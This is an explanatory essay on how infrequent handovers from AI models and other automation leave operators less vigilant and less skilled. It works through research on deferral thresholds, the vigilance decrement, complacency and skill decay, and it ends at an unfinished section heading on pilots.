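# How rare handovers from a model erode an operator's vigilance and manual skill

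## What rare handovers do to an operator, and how to count them

Many automated systems do most of a job and leave the rest to a person. An autopilot flies most of a long flight and returns control to the pilots when a sensor fails. A fraud-detection model clears or blocks nearly all of a shop's card payments and sends the doubtful ones to an analyst. A handover occurs when the system passes a decision or control to a human, who is called the operator. People often regard this arrangement as safe because they expect a competent operator to handle whatever the system can't.

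An operator's competence depends partly on how often the model hands over to them. As the model improves, handovers become rarer, and an operator who seldom gets one pays less attention, knows less about what is going on and falls out of practice. So anyone who designs such a system or judges its safety should start by working out how many handovers each operator will get, and of what kind.

### How a model decides what to hand over

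The simplest method is selective prediction, in which the model gives each case a confidence score and the designer picks a threshold. The model acts alone on cases that score above the threshold, and the rest can go to a human. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, sets out the two standard measures of such a system. Coverage is the fraction of cases the model answers. Selective risk is the model's average loss on those cases, which in the simplest setting is its error rate. A stricter threshold lowers both, so the model makes fewer mistakes on the cases it keeps and the human gets more work.

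*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) reports results for a small model that imitates a slower "teacher" in a video game. With the threshold at 0.9, the small model would act alone on 90.8% of 30,385 test states and hand the other 9.2% to a larger model or a person. It agreed with the teacher on 98.4% of the states it would keep and 96.1% of all states, which implies only about 73% agreement on the states it would hand over. A person taking those handovers would therefore get a high concentration of hard cases and few easy ones to warm up on.

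A threshold of 0.9 works as intended only if the model is calibrated, that is, if it is right about nine times in ten when its confidence is 90%. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) compared six models that choose from a list of answers and found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 2% to 8%. Calibration also affects the operator, because a software update that makes a model more confident raises coverage and makes handovers rarer, even if nobody changes the threshold.

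A confidence threshold also takes no account of the human, who may be just as unsure as the model on the cases handed over and might do more good on others. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give this as the reason for a second method, learning to defer ("deferral" is the machine-learning word for a handover). The designer trains a second component alongside the classifier to decide, case by case, whether the model or the human is more likely to be right. But Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most of this work treats the human's reliability as fixed. That is probably false for an operator who rarely gets a case, because the rule that picks the handovers also determines how much practice the operator gets.

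Coverage also doesn't show what happens to a case after the human takes over. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in businesses, judges a deployment by the reliability of the whole workflow, including human review. This seems the right standard for any system whose safety case depends on a person.

### Handovers with and without a warning

Every handover described so far is announced, meaning the system signals that a human should take over. A model that is confident and wrong gives no such signal. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, draw this distinction for automated cars. In a planned takeover, the car's software detects that it is reaching a limit and warns the driver. A silent failure is an unannounced handover. The car starts to drift, perhaps because it is following the wrong road marking, and the driver has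 to notice without a warning.

Out of 1,000 states, the game-playing model would hand over 92 and keep 908, and it would disagree with its teacher on about 15 of the 908. The 92 are announced handovers. If the teacher is right, the 15 are silent failures, which a person could catch only by watching. In general, with *N* cases, coverage *c* and selective risk *r*, there are *N*(1 − *c*) announced handovers and *N* × *c* × *r* silent failures. If nobody is watching, the silent failures are errors rather than handovers.

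Rare handovers harm an operator's performance differently depending on whether an alarm sounds. If one does, the operator need not have been watching, but still has to work out what is happening and respond competently. Without an alarm, the operator first has to notice that something is wrong, and someone who has watched a system work correctly for months has little reason to watch closely.

Measurements of requested takeovers therefore transfer badly to silent failures. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of driving studies, measures takeover time from the takeover request, which a silent failure doesn't have. Mole and colleagues note that in the laboratory drivers respond to silent failures within one or two seconds when the need to steer is urgent and obvious. But in their own experiment every 15-second trial contained a steering fault, though some were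 negligible, so the drivers had much more reason to expect one than a driver who has had three uneventful years.

Software agents also produce both announced and unannounced handovers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. A pause is an announced handover, while an interruption is only roughly an unannounced one. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

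### Attention, awareness and skill

The operator loses three things, at very different speeds.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but this leaves open who will notice when the alarm is broken. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the process is beyond control.

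An operator who doesn't follow a process as it moves on loses awareness of its current state over minutes to hours, and is then "out of the loop". Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up predictions and decisions they could use later, which they couldn't get from a glance at the dials. Road traffic takes less time to understand. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reports that people needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reproduce a traffic layout, and 20 seconds or more to judge the relative speeds of the cars. A designer should compare the time an operator needs with the time a failure allows. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle a failure that runs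 its course in a few seconds.

Skill fades over weeks to years. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and the process swings back and forth. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve, because people most easily recall what they use often.

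These losses are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies. A better display helps an expert who hasn't been following events, but it won't restore a lost skill. A week in a simulator may do that, though the operator still won't know what the plant has been doing this afternoon. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish both of these operators from a reviewer who looks at a case and simply goes along with the machine. That reviewer's problem is attention, even though they are looking at the screen.

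Bainbridge's broader argument is that automation removes the practice its human fallback depends on. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including abnormal conditions. Operators used to prepare for these by doing the ordinary work, which the machine now does. When a handover comes, something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. Her last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

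The damage can take years to show. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Macroresilience's blog essay *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* extends this concern to the next generation of operators, who never did the routine work. By then, returning to the older, less automated system makes things worse, because nobody knows how to use it. A good safety record in the first years after deployment is therefore weak evidence of safety in later years.

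Her paper is mostly argument, with few measurements, and it doesn't settle how quickly any of this happens. She made an exception for operators who get frequent alarms throughout the day, because they get plenty of experience as part of normal work. Her argument therefore depends on how often alarms occur, which a designer can calculate.

### Counting handovers per operator

The number of handovers an operator gets each month is the number of cases per operator multiplied by the share the model doesn't handle. With 1,000 cases a month, each operator gets 50 handovers at 95% coverage and 5 at 99.5%, so an increase of 4.5 percentage points in coverage removes nine tenths of the operator's practice.

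The next step is to split the handovers by kind, since practice on one kind of case may do little for another. An analyst who spends the month on stolen cards isn't learning much about fake refunds. Suppose there are ten kinds, all equally common:

| Coverage | Handovers per operator per month | Average gap between cases of one kind |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 6 days |
| 99% | 10 | 1 month |
| 99.5% | 5 | 2 months |
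| 99.9% | 1 | 10 months |

These gaps are averages, and real cases arrive irregularly. If cases arrive independently and at random, at 99.5% coverage an operator has about a 5% chance of going six months without seeing a given kind. With ten kinds, the chance of such a gap in at least one is about 40%. Gaps that long may matter. *Paramedic Out-of-hospital Cardiac Arrest Case Volume* cites an Australian study in which patients were less likely to survive when the paramedic had not treated a cardiac arrest for at least six months. The study did not involve automation, and the correlation may have other causes, but it is a reason to look at the time since the last case as well as the total number of cases.

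Some kinds are also more common in practice than others. Sollid, Sandberg and colleagues (2013), in *Do anaesthesiologists in pre-hospital care need concomitant clinical practice?*, calculated how often Norwegian emergency doctors who travel by helicopter and car perform each procedure. A full-time doctor could expect to put a breathing tube into an adult every two weeks, but into a child only every eight and a half months. The doctor could expect to insert a chest tube every seven months and to perform a surgical airway, which means cutting into the neck to let the patient breathe, once in 25 years. Together, the procedures in the study come to almost one a week, but that total doesn't measure how much practice a doctor gets at any one of them, such as putting a breathing tube into a child.

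Those figures also assume full-time duty of about 2,000 hours a year. The doctors in the study averaged 805 hours, and a quarter of them worked 273 or fewer. At 273 hours a year, a doctor would insert a breathing tube in an adult about once every three and a half months.

An average over a whole workforce can be even more misleading. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, recorded how many landings 126 pilots at one European airline had flown in the past 30 days. Short-haul pilots had flown about 16 on average, long-haul captains 3.5 and long-haul first officers 2.4. The mean for all 126 pilots is about 10, which isn't close to the figure for any of these groups. Total experience would also have been a poor guide to recent practice, since the long-haul captains had the most flight hours, nearly 15,000 on average.

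The deferral rule can create the same inequality by itself. Leitão and colleagues note that if one fraud analyst is better than all the others, current learning-to-defer methods will send that analyst every case, because they ignore limits on capacity. Similarly, if a rule splits 100 handovers a month evenly among the best four of 20 operators, those four get 25 each and the other sixteen get none, although the average is still 5 per operator. The system will depend on those sixteen when the four are asleep or ill. A designer should therefore ask for the number of handovers each operator receives and the time since each operator last handled each kind of case.

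Staffing also changes how many handovers each operator gets. A reader of the Macroresilience essay suggested giving one pilot fifty drones, so that overrides become frequent again. In the example above, giving each operator ten times as many cases would bring 5 handovers a month back up to 50. The essay's author replied that this probably helps if the pilot is on call and responds to distress signals, but that one person can monitor only so many drones. Larger caseloads therefore probably help with announced handovers but may make unannounced ones worse. They also leave fewer trained people in reserve.

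Organisations don't always have these numbers. Gan and Gan recount that in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found the Federal Aviation Administration poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly manually. A count also goes out of date as the model improves. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Operators can lose this much practice without anyone intending it, so the count needs repeating whenever the model changes.

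## Estimating how well operators notice a rare failure

To estimate harm from a count of silent failures, a designer needs to know what share of them the operator will notice. Researchers took up this question in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers hunting German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a patrol went on, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked for research and that the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job.

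In Mackworth's "clock test", published in 1948, people watched a clock-like hand for two hours and reported its rare double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Most later experiments have found a similar decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15.

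Even fresh observers miss signals. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, plots detection rates from three early experiments with about 30 signals an hour. The rates started at roughly 67%, 72% and 85%, and ended at a little over 50% in two experiments and about 75% in the other. A designer therefore needs an estimate of the starting rate as well as the decline.

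Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. An instruction in the manual to stay alert is therefore a weak safety measure. Feedback is hard to give when failures are rare, because there are few hits or misses to report.

### Sensitivity and criterion

An operator may miss a fault because it doesn't stand out from normal behaviour, or may half-notice it and decide that it isn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. As Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025), every event gives the observer some evidence that a signal is present. Ordinary events give less evidence on average than real signals, but the amounts vary and overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured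 in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal.

Suppose that ordinary events average 0 on the evidence scale and faults average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the operator reports anything above 1. The operator will then report 84% of the faults and, wrongly, 16% of the ordinary events. Half an hour later the operator reports only 69% of the faults. Either a loss of sensitivity or a stricter criterion could produce that figure:

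| | d′ | Criterion | Faults reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Sensitivity falls (averages move to 0.5 and 1.5) | 1 | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| Criterion tightens | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |

Only the false alarms differ, so a designer who records detections alone can't tell which change has occurred. An operator who has lost sensitivity needs a clearer display or a shorter watch, while one with a stricter criterion can still see the faults and might report more of them if false alarms carried less blame.

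A strict criterion is also a sensible response to rarity. To minimise the total harm from errors, an observer should report a fault when the evidence exceeds d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β is the odds against a fault, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. Suppose d′ is 2 and the two errors are equally harmful. If one event in ten is a fault, the best criterion is 2.1 and the observer catches 46% of the faults. If one in a thousand is a fault, the best criterion is about 4.5 and the observer catches fewer than 1%, even though d′ is unchanged. Treating a miss as a thousand times worse than a false alarm brings detection back to 84%, but the observer then raises about 160 false alarms for every fault that occurs, which few organisations would tolerate for long.

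Real people shift in the same direction, though they don't do this calculation. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which the share of events that were signals ranged from 2% to 36%. When signals were more common, people made more correct reports and more false alarms. A later analysis of 30 published studies suggested that people start a session expecting too many signals, then cut back until they report about as many as there are. On this account, an operator who has learned how rarely the model fails would report very few failures.

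The number of ordinary events matters as well. The event rate is how many things the operator checks per minute, and the signal rate is how many of those are faults. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more when signals are frequent and less when events are frequent, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. If a fraud analyst who watches one shop's payments takes on nine more shops of the same size, both rates rise tenfold. The extra fraud should help the analyst stay alert, but the extra payments should make that harder, and nobody can say in advance which effect will be larger.

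### What causes the decline

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers become less sensitive during a watch or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using a different task, found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only if events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. His subjects listened for a tone slightly louder than the rest. Their sensitivity fell at 30 tones a minute but not at 15, but they made fewer reports of all kinds at both speeds.

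A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions seemed to show that the loss of sensitivity was much more common than this. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues replied that much of the loss could be an artefact. Many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people almost never raise a false alarm. With a d′ of 4 and a criterion of 3, for example, an observer raises one in about 740 ordinary events, so a short session may contain none at all. If the observer then adopts a stricter criterion, hits fall but false alarms can't, so the researcher calculates a loss of sensitivity that didn't occur.

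Thomson and colleagues tested this with a task in which people looked for the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, they mixed in names of other animals, which caused more false alarms. When they compared only the targets with these lures, the criterion still tightened over time but sensitivity held steady.

The two 2025 papers reach different conclusions. Skinner and Giesbrecht conclude that researchers need better tasks, and suggest a stream of images in which a few stay on the screen for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8. This task produces a decrement within about three minutes, so researchers can repeat it many times in one session and adjust the instructions or rewards to provoke more false alarms. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts but argues against dismissing them all, partly because Thomson and colleagues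 left out much of the older literature.

The review also gives weight to the explanation that people sometimes stop paying attention altogether. A daydreaming observer reports no signals, real or false, which looks in the data like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani found good evidence of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses in one experiment. When other researchers applied the same method to a larger data set, they found evidence of lapses instead of lost sensitivity.

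For an operator who waits months for a failure, the criterion and lapses are probably larger worries than lost sensitivity. Lost sensitivity is more plausible in fast screening work, where the operator compares a stream of similar items against a standard. A designer can't check this by measuring each operator's d′, because one or two real failures are far too few to estimate it.

### Monitoring a machine that usually works

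Unlike Mackworth's subjects, who had no machine to rely on, an operator who supervises a model that is nearly always right has an extra reason to look elsewhere. Psychologists call the resulting poor monitoring complacency, though the word suggests a character flaw. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats attention as central to both complacency and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice.

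*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any the routine missed. For some people, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions the routine missed.

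When monitoring was the only task, people did it very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This suggests that people with several tasks had been directing their limited attention where it seemed most useful, and a steady machine did not seem to need it. An employer who installs a model and fills the operator's free time with other duties recreates the conditions under which monitoring failed. Handing the task back now and then might keep the operator alert much as an erratic model would, without making the model less reliable.

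The participants in that experiment met repeated failures. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), each person met only one in a 30-minute session, which is closer to real operation. One group did the steering, fuel and engine-monitoring tasks together, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. More people with all three tasks caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. The same was true of the simple vigilance task. Those who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late. The people with all three tasks were also worse at noticing that the automation had failed than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control.

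Single-failure experiments are hard to run well because each participant contributes only one yes or no. In a group of 20, one person's answer moves the detection rate by five percentage points. Researchers also can't calculate d′ for individual participants. These experiments are better at showing that detection gets worse over a session than at measuring how much worse it gets.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, raised reliability to levels they considered realistic. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, and were also tested on whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. High reliability severely impaired monitoring, and trust rose as reliability did. Monitoring declined further as people gained experience with the system,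 and it was worst on the most mentally demanding displays. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiments, adds that people who reported more trust in automation and more frequent use of it monitored less well overall.

Operators do not necessarily get better at supervising a system as they come to know it, though seeing it fail can help. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and varied how long the aid worked before it failed and whether this was its first or second failure. Failures changed people's trust and complacency more than correct recommendations did. An operator who has recently seen the model fail may therefore monitor it better than one who never has. If the model fails each operator only once in several months,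 many operators who face a failure will never have seen one before.

Supervising several machines at once produces a different pattern. In one simulation, 131 psychology students oversaw four uncrewed aircraft for two hours, with a new task about every 30 seconds. In the hardest task, software marked the enemy tanks in a photograph, and the student authorised or refused a strike after checking whether any of the marked tanks were friendly. Friendly tanks differed only slightly in their dimensions and gun barrels. The software's advice was right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other. With the less reliable software, accuracy held fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes, probably because the students could see on the map that the end was near. The decline was smaller with the more reliable software.

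Students in both groups also followed the software's advice on the strikes less over time, whereas complacency would have led them to follow it more. Perhaps this was because they had to approve every recommendation and even the better software was wrong more than one time in eight. Operators have neither of these reminders when a model seldom fails and acts without approval. The decline began late, which suggests that active work can delay it, though it did not prevent it.

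In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for road hazards that the automation might miss. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. They also reacted more slowly, and they rated the job as demanding and stressful even though automation gave them much less to do.

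Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up in which 60 licensed drivers had to tell cars that had stopped safely at junctions from cars that stuck out dangerously into their lane. Accuracy dropped by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes it was at best close to 88%, although the drivers knew what kind of hazard to look for and knew that the car could not detect it.

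The drivers got worse even though they had no other task, whereas the people who only monitored engines in the flight simulator did not. So giving an operator nothing else to do doesn't reliably prevent the decline. The content of the display may matter. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments with between 6 and 36 separate sources to watch, in which the decrement was small or absent over several hours, although people still missed a fair number of signals throughout. Other experiments with several displays produced a faster decrement, and the chapter has no full explanation for the difference. A designer would do better to test the actual display than to rely on general rules about complexity.

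### Why an alarm isn't enough

An alarm makes the operator notice a failure, but the operator still needs to work out what is happening. An analyst alerted to a burst of doubtful payments, for example, has to find out which shops are affected, when the burst began and which payments the model has already let through.

An experiment from 1995 shows this effect separately from the problem of noticing. People did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. When it failed and they had to decide without it, their decisions became slower, and this slowing was associated with poor awareness of the situation. The most likely cause, according to the paper, was a shift from active to passive processing. People who read a recommended route can skip considering the alternatives and what might go wrong with them, which they would have to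 do if they worked out the route themselves.

People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and reduce out-of-the-loop problems. An intermediate system might suggest options for the operator to choose from, or carry out the operator's plan. But a model that handles 99% of its cases alone is fully automated for those cases. At each handover, its operator starts with only what the handover screen shows and what they have time to look up.

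### Whether trained operators show the same losses

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a general law about these losses, called the "lumberjack effect" after the idea that taller trees fall further. Under this law, a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works but makes performance worse when it fails. The degree is higher when the machine does more of the work or takes over later stages of it, such as choosing an action instead of only sorting information.

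The evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The figures here are averages of Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1, calculated for each experiment. A higher degree of automation went with better routine performance (0.51), but also with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34), and with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). Workload fell too (−0.24), although that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

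The correlation with routine performance is clearly the strongest. The correlation for breakdowns is based on fewer experiments, since not all 18 measured it, and several that did found little or no effect. The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. A model that decides cases by itself is well past that point.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that we can learn little about complex workplaces from such experiments. They believe that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind, not just in degree, and that complex ones have emergent behaviour nobody can predict. They would rather build up knowledge from research in complex workplaces than deduce what will happen in a power plant from laboratory results. In the subtitle of their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they sum up their own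 experience as "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment".

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They had expert operators perform realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole plant, and did not find the predicted trade-off. Experts might escape it because they know the plant well, and because they may stay involved through other work even when the machine runs one procedure for them.

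Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, because few such data existed at the time. But as their title indicates, they don't regard the nuclear experiment as a proper test. Because experts are scarce, studies of them are often small and can easily miss a moderate effect, so finding no effect is weaker evidence than it sounds. Bayesian statistics would help, since they can measure how strongly the data favour "no effect" over "some effect".

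For someone designing a system of rare handovers, this dispute matters less than it first appears, because it is about how much of the task the machine does, and the designer is worried about how rarely it fails. An expert crew in a simulator, like the drivers in Mole and colleagues' experiment, has good reason to expect trouble. If that crew copes well under heavy automation, this is good evidence that heavy automation alone doesn't ruin an expert, but poor evidence of how the same crew would perform in the eleventh month without a failure.

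A similar objection applies to vigilance research as a whole. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, compiled 18 features of the classic vigilance experiment, such as an isolated subject, rare signals and a prolonged task. They looked for these features in 69 vigilance tasks from 39 publications about driving. Tasks that were part of normal driving shared only 36% of the features on average, and for another 46% of the features, the publication didn't specify whether they were present. The publications reported a signal rate for only 21% of these tasks, so we can't tell how rare the hazards were in most of them.

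Real jobs also include breaks, conversation and changes of task, which may protect attention. Critics of the laboratory work have suggested that the decrement comes largely from displays that bore people and leave them no control. They may be partly right, but the decrement was a problem in wartime aircraft before it was a laboratory finding, and the radar observers were trained people with a great deal at stake. Supervising a very reliable model is probably also closer to Mackworth's clock than ordinary driving is, because a supervisor mostly waits while a driver has to steer.

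### One failure in several months

An operator who works 40 hours a week and encounters one silent failure every three months watches for about 520 hours per failure, the equivalent of more than a thousand half-hour laboratory sessions. At the signal rate in the early vigilance experiments, the operator would have encountered over 15,000 signals in that time. No experiment described here used failures nearly this rare, so a designer who takes a detection rate from one of them is extrapolating far beyond its data.

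Operators probably notice a smaller share of rare failures in live work than in the laboratory. Rarer faults justify a stricter criterion, experience with a reliable system makes monitoring worse, and people in an experiment usually suspect that something will happen. Expertise, breaks and real consequences should improve detection in live work, but by an unknown amount. It seems reasonable to treat a laboratory figure as an optimistic guess, and to expect that some operators will not be looking at all when the failure comes.

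The kind of failure matters as much as its rarity. Most laboratory signals last only a moment, but Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over a watch if a signal stays in view until someone responds. If an operator has a 30% chance of spotting a persistent fault at each glance, and the glances are independent, the chance of spotting it within ten glances is 97%. Real glances aren't independent, because someone who has explained away an odd reading tends to do so again. Even so, designers can improve detection a lot by making faults large, lasting and hard to mistake for normal operation. This helps less when the harm is immediate, as when a payment goes through.

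The designer can then check how much the system's safety depends on the unknown share of failures that operators notice. Suppose 100 operators each get one silent failure every three months, or 400 a year in total. They would miss 40 a year if they noticed 90%, 200 if they noticed half, and 360 if they noticed a tenth. The experiments don't show which of these rates is right. If the system would be acceptable with 40 missed failures a year but not with 200, the designer has to measure the rate with these operators and this display, or add an independent automatic check that works even when nobody is watching.

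## Estimating how fast skill fades between handovers

An operator who notices a failure immediately may still handle it badly if they last did the work months ago. So once a designer has measured the gaps between handovers, they also need to know how much skill an operator loses in a gap of that length.

The first psychologists to study skill loss experimented on themselves. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a doctoral dissertation (Tatel, 2023), describes how one of them, Swift, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Early experiments of this kind found that people got worse without practice but relearned faster than they had learned the first time. Fast relearning is useful when an out-of-practice operator has a week to retrain, but it helps less in an emergency, when the operator has to perform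 well on the first attempt.

### What the meta-analyses found

The best-known summary of this research is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which drew 189 data points from 53 articles. Each data point is the difference, in standard deviations, between people's performance at the end of training and their performance after a period without practice. As Tatel illustrates, a loss of one standard deviation would take someone at the 90th percentile of newly trained people down to about the 61st, and an average person down to the 16th.

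Arthur and colleagues found almost no skill loss within a day of training and a loss of about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. Accuracy declined much more than speed (1.02 standard deviations against 0.33). But half of the data points came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year.

The average loss also doesn't rise steadily with the length of the gap. It was 1.01 standard deviations for gaps of one to seven days, 0.65 for gaps of one to three months, and 1.39 for gaps of three to six months. People don't regain a skill by waiting, so the studies with short gaps most likely used different tasks from the studies with long ones. When Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, but kept only skills with a physical component, accuracy fell by just 0.13 standard deviations in the first week. Perhaps performance fades much sooner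 on the tasks that Tatel left out, such as memorising nonsense syllables.

A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), is the journal version of Tatel's dissertation and pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. Skill loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy, and by 0.06 for speed and for measures that mix the two. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

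This analysis covers only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube. It excludes visual search and tasks that require only speaking or recognising an answer, so it is a reasonable guide for pilots and surgeons but a poor one for fraud analysts, whose work is nearly all judgement.

In the dissertation, the length of the gap also accounted for only about 14% of the real differences between results on accuracy. Accuracy fell about 0.11 standard deviations a month faster on laboratory tasks than on real-world tasks, so the overall average may exaggerate how quickly people lose the skills they use at work.

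Occasional chances to use the skill during the gap slowed the loss of accuracy by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. This is encouraging for designers, because a rare handover is one such chance. But most studies of decay tested people who had recently learned a task, and an operator with twenty years' experience may lose the skill more slowly. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) lists problems with the design, measurement and analysis of this research, and concludes that nobody knows definitively how much skill people retain.

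### How to read a half-life

A designer would like a single number for how fast a skill fades, and a recent theoretical paper offers two. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted a curve to the trend in the 1998 meta-analysis:

loss after *t* days = *A* × (1 − e^(−*mt*))

Here *A* is the loss a person would eventually reach with no practice, and *m* sets how quickly they approach it. The half-life, ln(2)/*m*, is the time the loss takes to reach half of *A*. Krakauer's fit gives half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones.

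These half-lives are the times taken to reach half of the eventual loss, not to lose half of the skill. Suppose that a fraud analyst in regular practice judges 90% of difficult payments correctly, and would fall to 70% after years without seeing any. The eventual loss is 20 percentage points. With a half-life of 48 days, the analyst would be at 80% after 48 days and 75% after 96. Losing half of the skill would put the analyst at 45% after 48 days, which is worse than a coin toss if the only choices are fraud and no fraud.

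The designer also can't tell from the half-life how large the eventual loss will be. Two skills could have a half-life of 48 days even if people eventually lost nearly all of one and hardly any of the other.

The table applies these half-lives to the earlier example of an operator with 1,000 cases a month and ten equally common kinds of case. It assumes that each case fully restores the skill and that the operator gets no other practice.

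| Coverage | Average gap between cases of one kind | Share of eventual loss, cognitive skill | Share of eventual loss, physical skill | Analyst's accuracy after the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 days | 8% | 4% | 88% |
| 99% | 1 month | 35% | 18% | 83% |
| 99.5% | 2 months | 58% | 32% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 10 months | 99% | 86% | 70% |

On this curve, most of the loss in cognitive skill occurs as coverage rises from 95% to 99.5%. By 99.9%, the analyst has almost no skill left to lose. How often to schedule extra practice also depends on the resources it takes and how much skill it restores.

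The 2025 meta-analysis doesn't support the same shape. It uses a straight line for accuracy which, as given in the dissertation, predicts a loss of 0.48 standard deviations after three months, 1.18 after a year and 2.12 after two years, with no levelling off. Tatel also tried curves, and one fitted the accuracy data better, but it implied that people would at some point improve without practice, so Tatel kept the line. A straight line can't hold forever either, because people can't lose more skill than they had.

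The data can't settle this, because only 14 of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main data set were longer than a year. Krakauer's figures are also much less precise than they look, since they come from a few summary averages. The claim that cognitive skills fade about twice as fast as physical ones is probably more useful than either half-life, partly because studies of pilots also suggest that cognitive skills fade faster.

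### What pilots keep and what they lose

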